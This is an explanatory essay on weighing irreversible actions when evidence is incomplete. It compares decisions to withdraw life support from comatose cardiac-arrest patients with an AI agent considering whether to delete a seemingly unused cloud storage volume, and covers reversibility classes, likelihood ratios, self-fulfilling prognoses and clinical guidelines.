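# How AI systems should weigh irreversible actions when evidence is suggestive but incomplete

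## What makes an action irreversible, and when is evidence incomplete?

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that would take so much money, effort or time to undo that doing so would defeat the purpose. Doctors, judges and engineers have long had to choose such actions on partial evidence, and now AI agents do too. Agents are AI systems that act through tools, for instance by running commands, moving money or sending messages, rather than only answering in text. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *Designing for Doubt* that a user can notice a chatbot's mistake and ignore it, whereas an agent's mistake may already have deleted a record or triggered a payment. An early mistake of that kind also limits what the agent's later steps can put right.

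Two decisions, one from intensive care and one from computing, share this structure.

In the first, a resuscitation team restarted a patient's heart, but several days later the patient is still in a coma and on a ventilator. Some tests, but not all, point to severe and lasting brain damage. The doctor and the family have to decide whether to withdraw life support, without which the patient will almost certainly die. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of deaths among these patients stem from the brain injury, most often because doctors withdraw life support when they expect a poor recovery.

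In the second case, a company has told an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent finds a storage volume, a virtual disk the company rents by the month. No machine is connected to it, nobody has read from it for months, and its name begins with "test". It looks unused, but it could hold the only copy of something a colleague needs once a year. Deleting it would end the charge and destroy whatever is on it.

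In each case, one option is permanent, and the evidence supports it but is not conclusive. The other option, continuing to treat or to pay, has drawbacks but leaves the choice open.

### Degrees of reversibility

Early research on automated planning used a yes-or-no definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the previous state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that made reversibility a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent.

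| Class | What an undo takes | Everyday agent action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the world has not changed | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An inverse action that restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
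| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only one at a prohibitive price | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

Zhai and colleagues use the first label, "idempotent", more narrowly than is usual in computing, for actions that leave the world as it was. The word usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of switching a setting on, even though that changes the setting.

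Suppose the user changes the request halfway through a task, and the new version conflicts with something the agent has already done. The class of that action determines the minimum work needed to recover. An idempotent action requires none, and a reversible one requires the inverse step, which is usually small. A compensable action always takes some work to put right, and after an irreversible one the agent cannot fully meet the new request. Zhai and colleagues stress that a more capable agent cannot escape these consequences once it has acted, since planning cannot recall an email that has arrived. They also define a task's "reversibility ratio" as the share of available tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible. The ratio is a crude guide to danger, because an agent with ninety-nine harmless tools and one that wipes disks scores 0.99.

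Kang and colleagues turn the idea into a number between 0 and 1. A human curator lists the undo step for each tool and attaches a weight *w* for confidence in it. The scoring then runs as follows:

- an exact inverse scores *w*;
- an undo that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds at the moment of acting, and 0 if it does not;
- a compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee;
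- an action that uses something up for good, or takes effect outside the system, scores 0.

A whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. A fully trusted compensation with a loss of 0.25 scores 0.75, and ten fully reversible steps followed by one permanent step score 0. The curator set the weights by judgement, and nobody has measured them. The score measures only the chance of recovery, not how much harm the action does. Permanently deleting a blank note is irreversible but trivial, while a refundable payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent until the refund comes.

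A command's name is not enough to tell whether its effects can be undone, because some can be undone only under certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the party who wants that state back must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

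An agent can delete the storage volume with the same command each time, but whether the deletion can be undone depends on the backups. If the agent has saved a complete copy that it can restore itself, the deletion is close to reversible. If only the cloud provider's engineers hold a backup, recovery depends on other people and how fast they answer. Waghmare and Sufi class such cases as "hard to recover", between compensable and irreversible. If the provider erases backups after thirty days, the deletion then becomes permanent. If no copy exists anywhere, it is permanent from the start.

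An action also gets harder to undo once other people have built on its result. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file they tried. Whether closing a browser tab is reversible depends on the browser and on where the text was typed. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, text typed into a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

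Researchers disagree about how to classify some ordinary actions, most clearly sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which classifies the actions of agents that operate a screen, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can still delete the stored message, because its readers keep what they have learned. Each view seems right for some emails. A correction repairs a wrong meeting time fairly well, but it cannot undo the leak of a salary list. Degrees of reversibility therefore apply to an action's effects, and one action can have several.

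People using the same definitions can still disagree about how hard an action is to undo. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and compared them with the labels in the pair's own draft registry. The ratings matched for 75 tools. Sufi rated 67 as harder to undo than the registry did and six as easier. Neither list is authoritative, but the differences suggest that people can disagree about which effects count and who would have to repair them.

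Withdrawing life support is clearly irreversible, because no one can undo the patient's death at any price. Continuing treatment is different, because a doctor who continues today can still withdraw it tomorrow.

### What a test result says about a patient

The other half of the problem is the evidence. A prior probability is how likely a hypothesis is before a particular piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior probability is how likely it is afterwards. The link between them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for a hypothesis and its negation,

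posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed people in German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. For 83 of them, staff checked within seven days whether the pupils reacted to light and whether the eyes blinked when the cornea was touched. A year later, the researchers classified outcomes as good (at worst moderate disability) or poor (severe disability or death).

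| | Poor outcome | Good outcome | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both reflexes absent | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| At least one reflex present | 35 | 24 | 59 |
| Total | 54 | 29 | 83 |

If absent reflexes are taken to predict a poor outcome, the test's sensitivity is the share of patients with a poor outcome whose reflexes were absent (19 of 54, or 35%). Its specificity is the share of patients with a good outcome whose reflexes were present (24 of 29, or 83%). The false positive rate is the share of patients with a good outcome who recovered despite absent reflexes (5 of 29, or 17%). The *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* suggest that the false positive rate may matter most when doctors counsel a family about a likely poor outcome.

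The false positive rate is the share of recovered patients who had no reflexes when tested. A family that knows the test result is more likely to ask how often patients with that result recover. Of the 24 patients without reflexes, 5 recovered, which is 21%. The two figures are close here, but they can be far apart.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a finding changes the odds of an outcome. Reflexes were absent in 35% of patients with a poor outcome and 17% of those with a good one, a ratio of about 2. Before the test, the odds of a poor outcome in this group were 54 to 29, or 1.86, which is a probability of 65%. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 3.8, or 79%, which matches the 19 in 24 in the table. In a ward where only 20% of patients do badly, the same finding with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 34%. The probability of a poor outcome therefore depends on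 how common poor outcomes are in the group as well as on the test's accuracy.

A ratio of 2 is modest. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, report a rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 is strong evidence in most circumstances. In their example, a history of very heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 69%. Strong evidence can therefore still leave nearly one chance in three of being wrong. The opposite result in the German count was even weaker evidence, since 35 of the 59 patients who had kept at least one reflex still did badly.

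The same arithmetic applies to the storage volume. An abandoned disk would typically go months without being read, but so would a yearly archive. If every abandoned volume and half of the needed ones go unread for that long, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of abandonment. The agent should not multiply this by a second ratio because no machine is connected to the volume. A disconnected disk cannot be read, so the two signs are largely the same evidence.

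### Suggestive but incomplete

Evidence is suggestive but incomplete when it favours one hypothesis, leaves a serious chance that the other is true, and could still grow before the decision. For example, a patient without reflexes in the first week will probably have a poor outcome, but about one in five such patients recovers, and more examinations are still to come. When Goetze and colleagues instead used the latest check within fourteen days, only one of the 33 patients with a good outcome lacked both reflexes.

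A probability alone does not show whether evidence is incomplete in this sense. Hill (2019) illustrates the point with the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence (which way it points, and how far) and its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, each black or white. You have drawn two balls from the first urn, putting each back, and one was black. You have drawn a million from the second in the same way, and half were black. The sensible probability that the next ball is black may be one half for both urns, but the first estimate is more fragile. If you began by treating every possible mixture as equally likely, one more black ball from the first urn would move your estimate from 1/2 to 3/5, while one more from the second would barely change it.

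The patient count has this weakness too. Its false positive rate of 17% is based on only 29 people who recovered, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 36%. A doctor who quotes only the 17% leaves out how little evidence supports it.

Evidence can also be complete and still leave the outcome uncertain. Before a fair coin is tossed, the probability of heads is one half, and further study cannot improve on that estimate. In intensive care, the 2025 European guidelines, as *The neurological phoenix* summarises them, recognise a case where evidence is incomplete as an indeterminate outcome that calls for prolonged observation. For AI agents, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "verification gap" when an agent cannot confirm something its next step depends on, for example because a web page may be out of date or a tool returns an unclear reply. The agent can close some gaps with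 one query, such as a request for the list of machines connected to a volume. But a colleague's plans for using the volume in January may not be written down, in which case the agent can learn them only by asking or waiting.

### Evidence that the act destroys

Waiting brings different kinds of evidence, and an irreversible act affects them differently. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses the term "independent learning" for information that arrives with time whatever one decides. The paper considers irreversible economic development, where people learn about the consequences whether or not the development goes ahead. Both recurring decisions involve such evidence. A laboratory will report on a blood sample that a nurse has already taken, even if the patient dies first. A colleague back from leave on Monday can say what the volume was for, whether or not it still exists.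 This information still arrives after the irreversible act, but too late to be useful.

Other evidence is available only until the irreversible action is taken. The files on the volume are the best guide to whether anyone needs them, and deleting the volume destroys them. Only continued treatment can show whether a comatose patient would have woken. Goetze and colleagues had test results for 39 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn life support early, and could compare them with the other patients' results. But they could not use the 39 patients' deaths to check the predictions, because a death after withdrawal is "uninformative for that purpose".

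An irreversible action can also produce evidence. If a forgotten nightly job depended on the deleted volume, the job will fail and someone will complain, so the agent will learn that the data mattered after it is gone. A lack of complaints is harder to interpret, because the data may have been worthless or its owner may need it only once a year.

Permanence and the loss of evidence often go together, but they are separate properties. Restarting a crashed server is easy to reverse, in that the service comes back, but it wipes the memory that might have shown why the server crashed. A settled payment is permanent but leaves an excellent record. A full copy of the storage volume solves both problems, since the deletion can be undone and the files can still be inspected. No such copy exists for the patient, and even a complete archive of scans and test results would not show whether that person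 would have recovered.

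## How can an early prognosis come true because doctors act on it?

When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the hospital records a poor outcome, which is what the doctors had predicted. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call a prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy when people act on it in a way that affects the thing it is about, and the predicted outcome happens as a result. After a cardiac arrest the sequence runs like this:

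1. A test points to a poor outcome.
2. The doctor and the family decide to withdraw life support.
3. The patient dies.
4. The hospital, or a researcher studying the test, counts the death as a poor outcome that the test correctly predicted.
5. The test's record improves, and the next doctor has more reason to trust it.

An invented example shows how misleading the record can become. Suppose a ward has 200 comatose patients, half of whom would recover well if treatment continued. A test gives a bad result for 60 of the 100 who would not recover well and, wrongly, for 10 of the 100 who would.

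| | Doctors keep treating everyone | Doctors withdraw after every bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good outcomes | 100 | 90 |
| Good outcomes after a bad result | 10 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| Poor outcomes | 100 | 110 |
| Poor outcomes after a bad result | 60 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 64% |

In the right-hand column, ten patients who would have recovered have died, so the test appears never to be wrong about a patient who could recover. Its measured sensitivity has also risen, because the ten deaths count as poor outcomes that it correctly predicted. If doctors withdrew treatment after only half of the bad results, picked at random, five of the ten would survive and show that the test was wrong about them. The measured false positive rate would then be about 5%, half its true value.

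Self-fulfilling prognoses also shape doctors' own judgement. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out that clinicians become experts by adjusting their judgement to their patients' outcomes. When a patient dies after life support is withdrawn, the death seems to confirm the pessimistic prognosis that led to the withdrawal. They also cite research suggesting that warning clinicians about such biases does little good.

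A pessimistic prognosis can also shorten a patient's life by leading doctors not to start treatment. According to *Burying our mistakes*, patients whom doctors expect to do badly may never receive a ventilator, pressure monitoring inside the skull or brain surgery. The paper attributes as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury to decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment.

### Why the mistakes stay hidden

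Mertens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. In a "transformative" one, the patient would have recovered if treatment had continued. In an "operative" one, the patient would have done badly anyway, and withdrawing treatment only determined how the poor outcome came about. Doctors worry about the transformative kind because a patient who could have recovered dies. But after the death nobody can tell which kind it was, except perhaps from an autopsy. Mertens and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot learn from the correct predictions either, because they cannot separate them from the wrong ones.

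By contrast, when reassuring tests lead doctors to continue treatment and the patient never wakes, they learn that the prognosis was too hopeful. Doctors and families live with the consequences, sometimes for years, and have a strong motive to avoid repeating the mistake. They never see the patients who would have recovered if treatment had continued. Mertens and colleagues fear that this lopsided experience will make prognoses even more pessimistic, especially since people already tend to put avoiding a terrible outcome ahead of securing a good one. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

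They do not conclude that withdrawing treatment is wrong. If doctors kept treating patients to check a poor prognosis, some patients would survive in a condition they would never have accepted. Good care can therefore require withdrawing treatment, even though doctors then can't find out whether the prognosis was correct.

The errors can also pass from one test to the next. Suppose researchers try a new test in the invented ward while doctors still act on the old one. Even if the new test were perfect and gave a good result for all ten patients the old test got wrong, those ten would be dead. The researchers would count ten mistakes against it, and a test that repeated the old one's errors would look better. This is a concern for tests in use. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which checks whether the brain responds to electrical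 stimulation of a nerve.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding a new test's results from the doctors who treat the patient. A review that Mertens and colleagues cite found that only 9 of 73 prognostic studies reported doing so. But hiding brain-wave recordings made for research may also hide seizures that doctors ought to treat.

Machine learning adds another way for the errors to persist. A hospital that uses a brain-wave test collects recordings paired with patient outcomes, which can be used to train an algorithm. If doctors withdrew treatment whenever the test looked bad, those outcomes partly reflect their decisions. The algorithm then learns to reproduce the doctors' earlier judgements, including the mistaken ones, and can make the bias worse if doctors act on its output.

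Many researchers do not report enough for a reader to judge how much this bias affects their results. Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues, in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*, reviewed 221 papers on prognostic tests published up to the end of 2022. About half (109) mentioned the bias, and 43 described some way of reducing it. Only 27 gave the rate at which doctors withdrew life support. The researchers kept the test under study out of the judgements that led to withdrawal in just one paper.

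### What experts thought of the patients who died

Elmer and colleagues asked experts to estimate what would have happened, because nobody could observe it. Their study included 2,391 adults from a single-centre registry in Pittsburgh who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and July 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a poor outcome that doctors could observe directly: 94 left hospital still unresponsive and 246 met the criteria for brain death.

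The remaining 1,431 patients died, and their chances of recovery were uncertain. The paper's abstract describes them all as dying after withdrawal, but according to the full results, 867 died after withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the 564 because doctors who expected little recovery might have held back treatments such as dialysis.

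So many cases are uncertain that the usual statistical precaution, calculating the result under the worst and best assumptions, gives a range too wide to be useful. The share of the 2,391 patients who did well is 26% if researchers count every uncertain case as a poor outcome and 86% if they count every one as a possible recovery.

The 38 experts came from several countries, and each met at least two of three conditions: they had cared for more than 150 patients after cardiac arrest, published more than three papers on the subject in three years, or helped to lead a large trial. They met by video in groups of three or four, looked at the original brain scans and brain-wave recordings, and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued,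 using a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | Every expert thought so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The main result, 63.8%, is the share of patients for whom at least one expert in a small group estimated a chance of recovery of 1% or more, not the share who could have been saved. If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. Random variation between experts also raises the figure. If three experts each independently had a 20% chance of choosing 1% or more for any given patient, at least one would do so for 49% of patients. The median estimate across all the experts' answers was below 1%.

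Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% figure because medical professionals in an earlier international survey had identified it as clinically relevant. "Recovery" here includes patients who wake but depend on others for daily care, because many of them improve after leaving hospital.

The disagreement between experts may be more troubling than the headline figure. For 45.7% of the patients, the highest and lowest answers were at least two steps apart on the seven-step scale. When Elmer and colleagues showed experts 34 of the same cases again at least a year later, without telling them the cases were repeats, the median change in their answers was zero. Since the experts disagreed with one another but were fairly consistent over time, what a family hears may depend on which doctor is on duty.

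The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they had not seen what would have happened to those patients if it had continued. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders did. The rating scale may have raised the estimates, since some people feel they should use every step on a scale.

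As a check, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The experts' median estimate was in the highest range, above 50%, and their lowest was between 25% and 50%. These cases may have been easier because the experts saw information up to the day the patient left hospital. The check shows that experts can recognise patients who go on to recover under full treatment, but not whether an estimate of 1% or 5% is accurate for a patient who died on the fourth day.

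### Comparison with hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment

Another approach is to find similar patients in places where doctors seldom withdraw life support. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients from two large international trials. Doctors had withdrawn their life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers compared these patients with 975 from a South Korean registry and 245 from an Italian study.

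For every patient, the researchers calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability that doctors would withdraw treatment from a patient with the same characteristics. The Korean comparison used age, sex, earlier illnesses, the time it took to restart the heart and several other details of the arrest. The Italian comparison used fewer characteristics because the records were more limited. Where possible, the researchers then paired each patient whose treatment was withdrawn with another patient who had a similar score and the same number of unfavourable findings from the 2021 European guidelines. Under those guidelines, two or more of these findings make a poor outcome likely, while one or none leaves the prognosis indeterminate.

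Among patients with two or more unfavourable findings, the researchers matched those whose treatment was withdrawn with Korean patients in 133 pairs and with Italian patients in 69. Six months later, all the patients whose treatment was withdrawn had died. Of their matches, 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones were alive with severe disability, and none had recovered well enough to live independently. In fact, none of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more findings, matched or not, recovered that well. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if an event never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, which here is about 0.7%.

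For the matched patients as a whole, the result was very different.

| Good outcome at six months | Withdrawn patients | Matched patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean comparison | 1 of 298 (0.3%) | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Italian comparison | 0 of 166 (0%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

The paper's abstract attributes these percentages to patients with an indeterminate prognosis, but the detailed results show that they cover all the matched patients, roughly half of whom had two or more unfavourable findings. Since nobody with two or more such findings recovered well, all 55 Korean patients with good outcomes must have been among the other 148, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian patients gives 43 of 94, or 46%. Some of these patients had too few tests to be classified properly, but the gap for patients without two unfavourable findings is still about twice as wide as the abstract suggests.

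These results support the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies, mainly for patients whose findings did not agree. When several findings agreed, it seems that few or no patients lost a good recovery because treatment was withdrawn, and some would otherwise have survived with severe disability. When the findings did not agree, doctors withdrew treatment from patients similar to those who quite often recovered in Korea and Italy. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 18% of all patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have had a good outcome if it had continued.

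Matching can only balance recorded factors, so it fails when a doctor notices something relevant to recovery that isn't in the data. It works best when similar patients receive different treatment for reasons unrelated to their chances of recovery, such as a country's laws and customs. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 papers and found that withdrawal also varies with age, race, insurance, family preferences and the habits of the hospital. Some of these may also affect how well a patient does, for instance through rehabilitation after discharge.

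The groups also differed in other ways. The withdrawn patients came from randomised trials, mostly of cardiac arrests caused by heart problems, while the Korean and Italian studies covered arrests from all causes. Doctors in the trials typically checked four of the guideline findings, compared with two in Korea, so a Korean patient with one bad result may have had others that nobody looked for. Unseen findings would make the Korean patients sicker than they appeared, which cannot explain why they did better.

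Timing is a more serious problem. Half of the withdrawals took place more than 143 hours after the arrest, in patients who had still not woken. The matching variables do not include whether the paired patient was still in a coma at that hour. A patient in Korea who woke on the fourth day would count as a good outcome, but doctors would not have considered withdrawing that patient's treatment on the sixth. If there were many such patients, the comparison overstates the number of recoveries that withdrawal prevented.

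Another result from Lagebrant and colleagues is also a reason for caution. When they matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment had continued, 31 to 32% had a good outcome whether or not the hospitals allowed withdrawal. This does not rule out preventable deaths. The 88 or so lost recoveries they estimate would be only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, and better care in other respects could offset a loss of that size.

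The experts in Pittsburgh were much less hopeful, agreeing on a 10% or greater chance of recovery for only 1.3% of their cases. In the matched comparison, the estimated share of lost recoveries was 18%. Part of the gap arises because the Pittsburgh cases included early withdrawals and many deaths from organ failure, half of them within 15 hours of the arrest. The rest could be because the experts shared the pessimism they were supposed to be checking, or because the matched patients were less ill than they seemed. The evidence isn't enough to tell which, and the true figure may well lie between the two.

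### Head injuries and brain haemorrhage

The same loop can arise wherever a prognosis leads to less treatment. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) applied the matching method to traumatic brain injury (damage from a blow or a fall), using data from TRACK-TBI, a study at 18 American trauma centres. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 90 patients, half of them within 5.4 days. The paper matched 80 of the 90 with comparable patients whose treatment continued.

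Researchers could follow 56 of these comparison patients to six months, and 31 had died by then. Sanders reports that more than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence, while the hospital group's own announcement, Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), gives more than 40%. That is roughly one in seven to one in five of all 56 patients. Researchers could not match some patients, including the oldest and most severely injured, because too few similar people had received continued treatment. Consistent withdrawal creates this shortage of comparison patients.

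How long researchers follow patients also affects whether a poor prognosis looks correct. *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (UPMC, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 500 patients with severe head injuries by Shawn Eagle and colleagues at the hospital group UPMC. Over a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had regained some independence by two years, and more than one in ten survivors improved during the second year. A researcher who stopped at six months would have counted a poor prognosis as correct for some of these patients. The figures describe patients who had already survived for months, so they overstate the prospects of someone injured only days ago. Eagle also accepts that withdrawing life-sustaining treatment is sometimes the right decision.

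The concern is older for bleeding in the brain. In 2001 Becker, Baxter and Cohen argued in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome, and that withdrawing support had biased the statistical models doctors used. They also gave clinicians descriptions of patients with severe bleeds, without the outcomes. The clinicians generally saw no hope of a good outcome, although some such patients had done better than expected under full treatment. The Pittsburgh experts did not show this pessimism about their 30 recovered patients, but they had more information and were judging a different condition.

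Much of the later research concerns do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to restart the heart if it stops. Such an order should not affect other treatment. But *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) summarises a large study of Californian hospitals, which found that even patients without an order died more often in hospitals that wrote many of them on the first day. The orders seem to accompany less intensive care in general. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) reports that survival improved markedly at one centre after staff introduced a standard package of early care, and that a fall in first-day orders accounted for the link between the package and survival.

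Morgenstern and colleagues tested a widely used prognostic score on 109 patients with a brain haemorrhage and reduced consciousness at five American hospitals. Nobody planned a do-not-resuscitate order or a withdrawal of support for these patients in the first five days. The score, which combines the size and location of the bleed with age and level of consciousness, predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 20.2% died.

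The gap of about 30 percentage points probably overstates the effect of avoiding early limits on treatment. There was no comparison group, the score was more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since then. The researchers also left out 148 patients who received an early order, who were older and less conscious on arrival. The score adjusts for some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

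Even with fewer deaths, most patients did not recover. After 90 days, 30% could at least walk without another person's help, about 21% needed more help but were not bedridden, another 21% were bedridden and needed constant care, and 27% had died. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that families need figures like these, from patients who received full treatment, to decide which risks the patient would have wanted to take.

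## How much do delay and repeated testing reduce mistaken withdrawal?

Intensive care doctors have adopted rules to make mistaken prognoses less likely. They wait at least three days, check that drugs are not hiding the patient's true condition, and predict a poor outcome only when several tests agree. If the tests do not agree, they keep treating the patient and test again.

Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, set out the newest European version, and Resuscitation Council UK uses the same wording. It covers patients who are still not awake and obeying commands 72 hours after their heart restarted. The doctor then takes four steps:

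1. Rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, such as sedatives, muscle relaxants, low body temperature, very low blood pressure or severe infection.
2. Count the unfavourable findings from six kinds of test. Two or more make a poor outcome likely.
3. If the findings do not meet that rule, look for signs of recovery, such as pulling away from pain or a continuous, normal-voltage brain-wave recording.
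4. If there are no such signs either, treat the outcome as indeterminate, keep observing the patient and repeat the assessment.

| Test | What it measures | Unfavourable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil and corneal reflexes | Whether the brainstem reacts to light in the eye and touch on its surface | Both reflexes absent at 72 hours or later |
| Somatosensory evoked potentials | Whether a small electric pulse to a nerve in the arm produces a response in the brain's outer layer | No response on either side at 24 hours or later |
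| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | The brain's electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | A nearly flat trace, or bursts of activity between flat stretches, after 24 hours |
| Neuron-specific enolase (NSE) | A protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood | More than 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours |
| Watching for muscle jerks | Abnormal activity in the injured brain | Continuous jerking across the body for at least 30 minutes, within 72 hours |
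| CT or MRI scan | Swelling and other damage from lack of oxygen | Widespread, extensive damage |

Under the rule, doctors can run most of these tests before 72 hours but should not draw a conclusion until then. Some evidence is best collected early, because EEG signs of possible recovery are clearest in the first 24 to 36 hours and NSE is most informative at 48 to 72 hours.

Sedation can add to the wait. Nolan and colleagues suggest waiting at least five half-lives of the longest-lasting drug, by which time about 3% of it remains. For propofol, a short-acting sedative, that usually means at least a day, and longer if the kidneys or liver are failing.

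The Neurocritical Care Society's *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* also require a 72-hour wait, counted from rewarming if doctors have cooled the patient. They add that coma beyond that point "must not be equated with a poor neurological prognosis". They are stricter about some tests. A high NSE level counts as one of the two findings in Europe, but the Society's guidelines do not treat it as reliable because studies disagree on the threshold.

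### Why three days, and why two tests?

Nobody has tested the 72-hour rule by randomly assigning patients to an earlier or later prognosis. The Society's panel strongly recommends the wait but says that the evidence for it "cannot be graded", because doctors are too sure of its value to run such a trial. The argument for waiting is that 64% to 88% of patients who wake without having been cooled do so within 72 hours, so doctors who wait don't have to predict whether those patients will wake.

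In the studies the panel reviewed, 67% to 88% of patients who woke later also had a good long-term outcome. In a study from Taiwan, where the law restricts withdrawal of life support, 7% of all survivors woke after more than seven days, and about three quarters of these made an excellent recovery. Sedatives explain some late awakenings. Nolan and colleagues cite a comparison of 460 patients before and after a change of sedatives, in which the odds of waking late were about 92% lower with the shorter-acting combination.

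Hospitals do not always wait 72 hours before withdrawing treatment for neurological reasons. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of such early withdrawal ranged from 20% to 60% and was lower where neurologists saw a larger share of patients.

Two tests are required because one may reveal an error in the other. If each test wrongly indicated a poor outcome for 10% of the patients who would recover, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 1% of them. But the errors can have a common cause. Sedatives can suppress both the corneal reflex and the EEG, so agreement between those two tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Drugs have less effect on the response to a nerve pulse and none on scans.

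In three studies with a total of 1,791 patients, the 2021 version of the European rule produced no false positives, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 3.7%. In one of the studies, from Korea, doctors withdrew life support from only 12 patients, so self-fulfilling prophecies can explain little of its result. But the rule left almost half of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis, and 21% of those recovered. Nolan and colleagues added the signs of recovery in 2025 partly to shrink this group.

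### What changed in the second week

In a German study by Goetze and colleagues, doctors repeatedly tested 101 patients in eight hospitals and did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. The patients were still comatose at three days, although staff had stopped sedation. A year later, 33 had a good outcome and 68 a poor one. The table gives each test's false positive rate, using the latest result in each period, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

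| Finding | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both brainstem reflexes absent | 5 of 29, or 17.2% (6–36%) | 1 of 33, or 3.0% (0–16%) |
| Worst EEG patterns | 2 of 19, or 10.5% (1–33%) | 0 of 20, or 0% (0–17%) |

The median reflex test in the first column took place on the fifth day, so waiting 72 hours did not make that test safe on its own. This conflicts with Benghanem and colleagues, who report that the absence of both reflexes after 72 hours is 100% specific. The German staff checked pupils by hand, which may explain part of the difference. The Society's guidelines cite a study in which an automated device detected responses in up to a third of the pupils that staff had judged unreactive.

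The two columns cover slightly different groups of patients, because more people had a result by day 14. Goetze and colleagues also compared the first and last results within the fourteen days. Among the 33 patients who recovered, the false positive rate for the reflexes was 18.2% (six patients) with the first result and 3.0% (one patient) with the last. For the EEG, the rate fell from 10% to zero.

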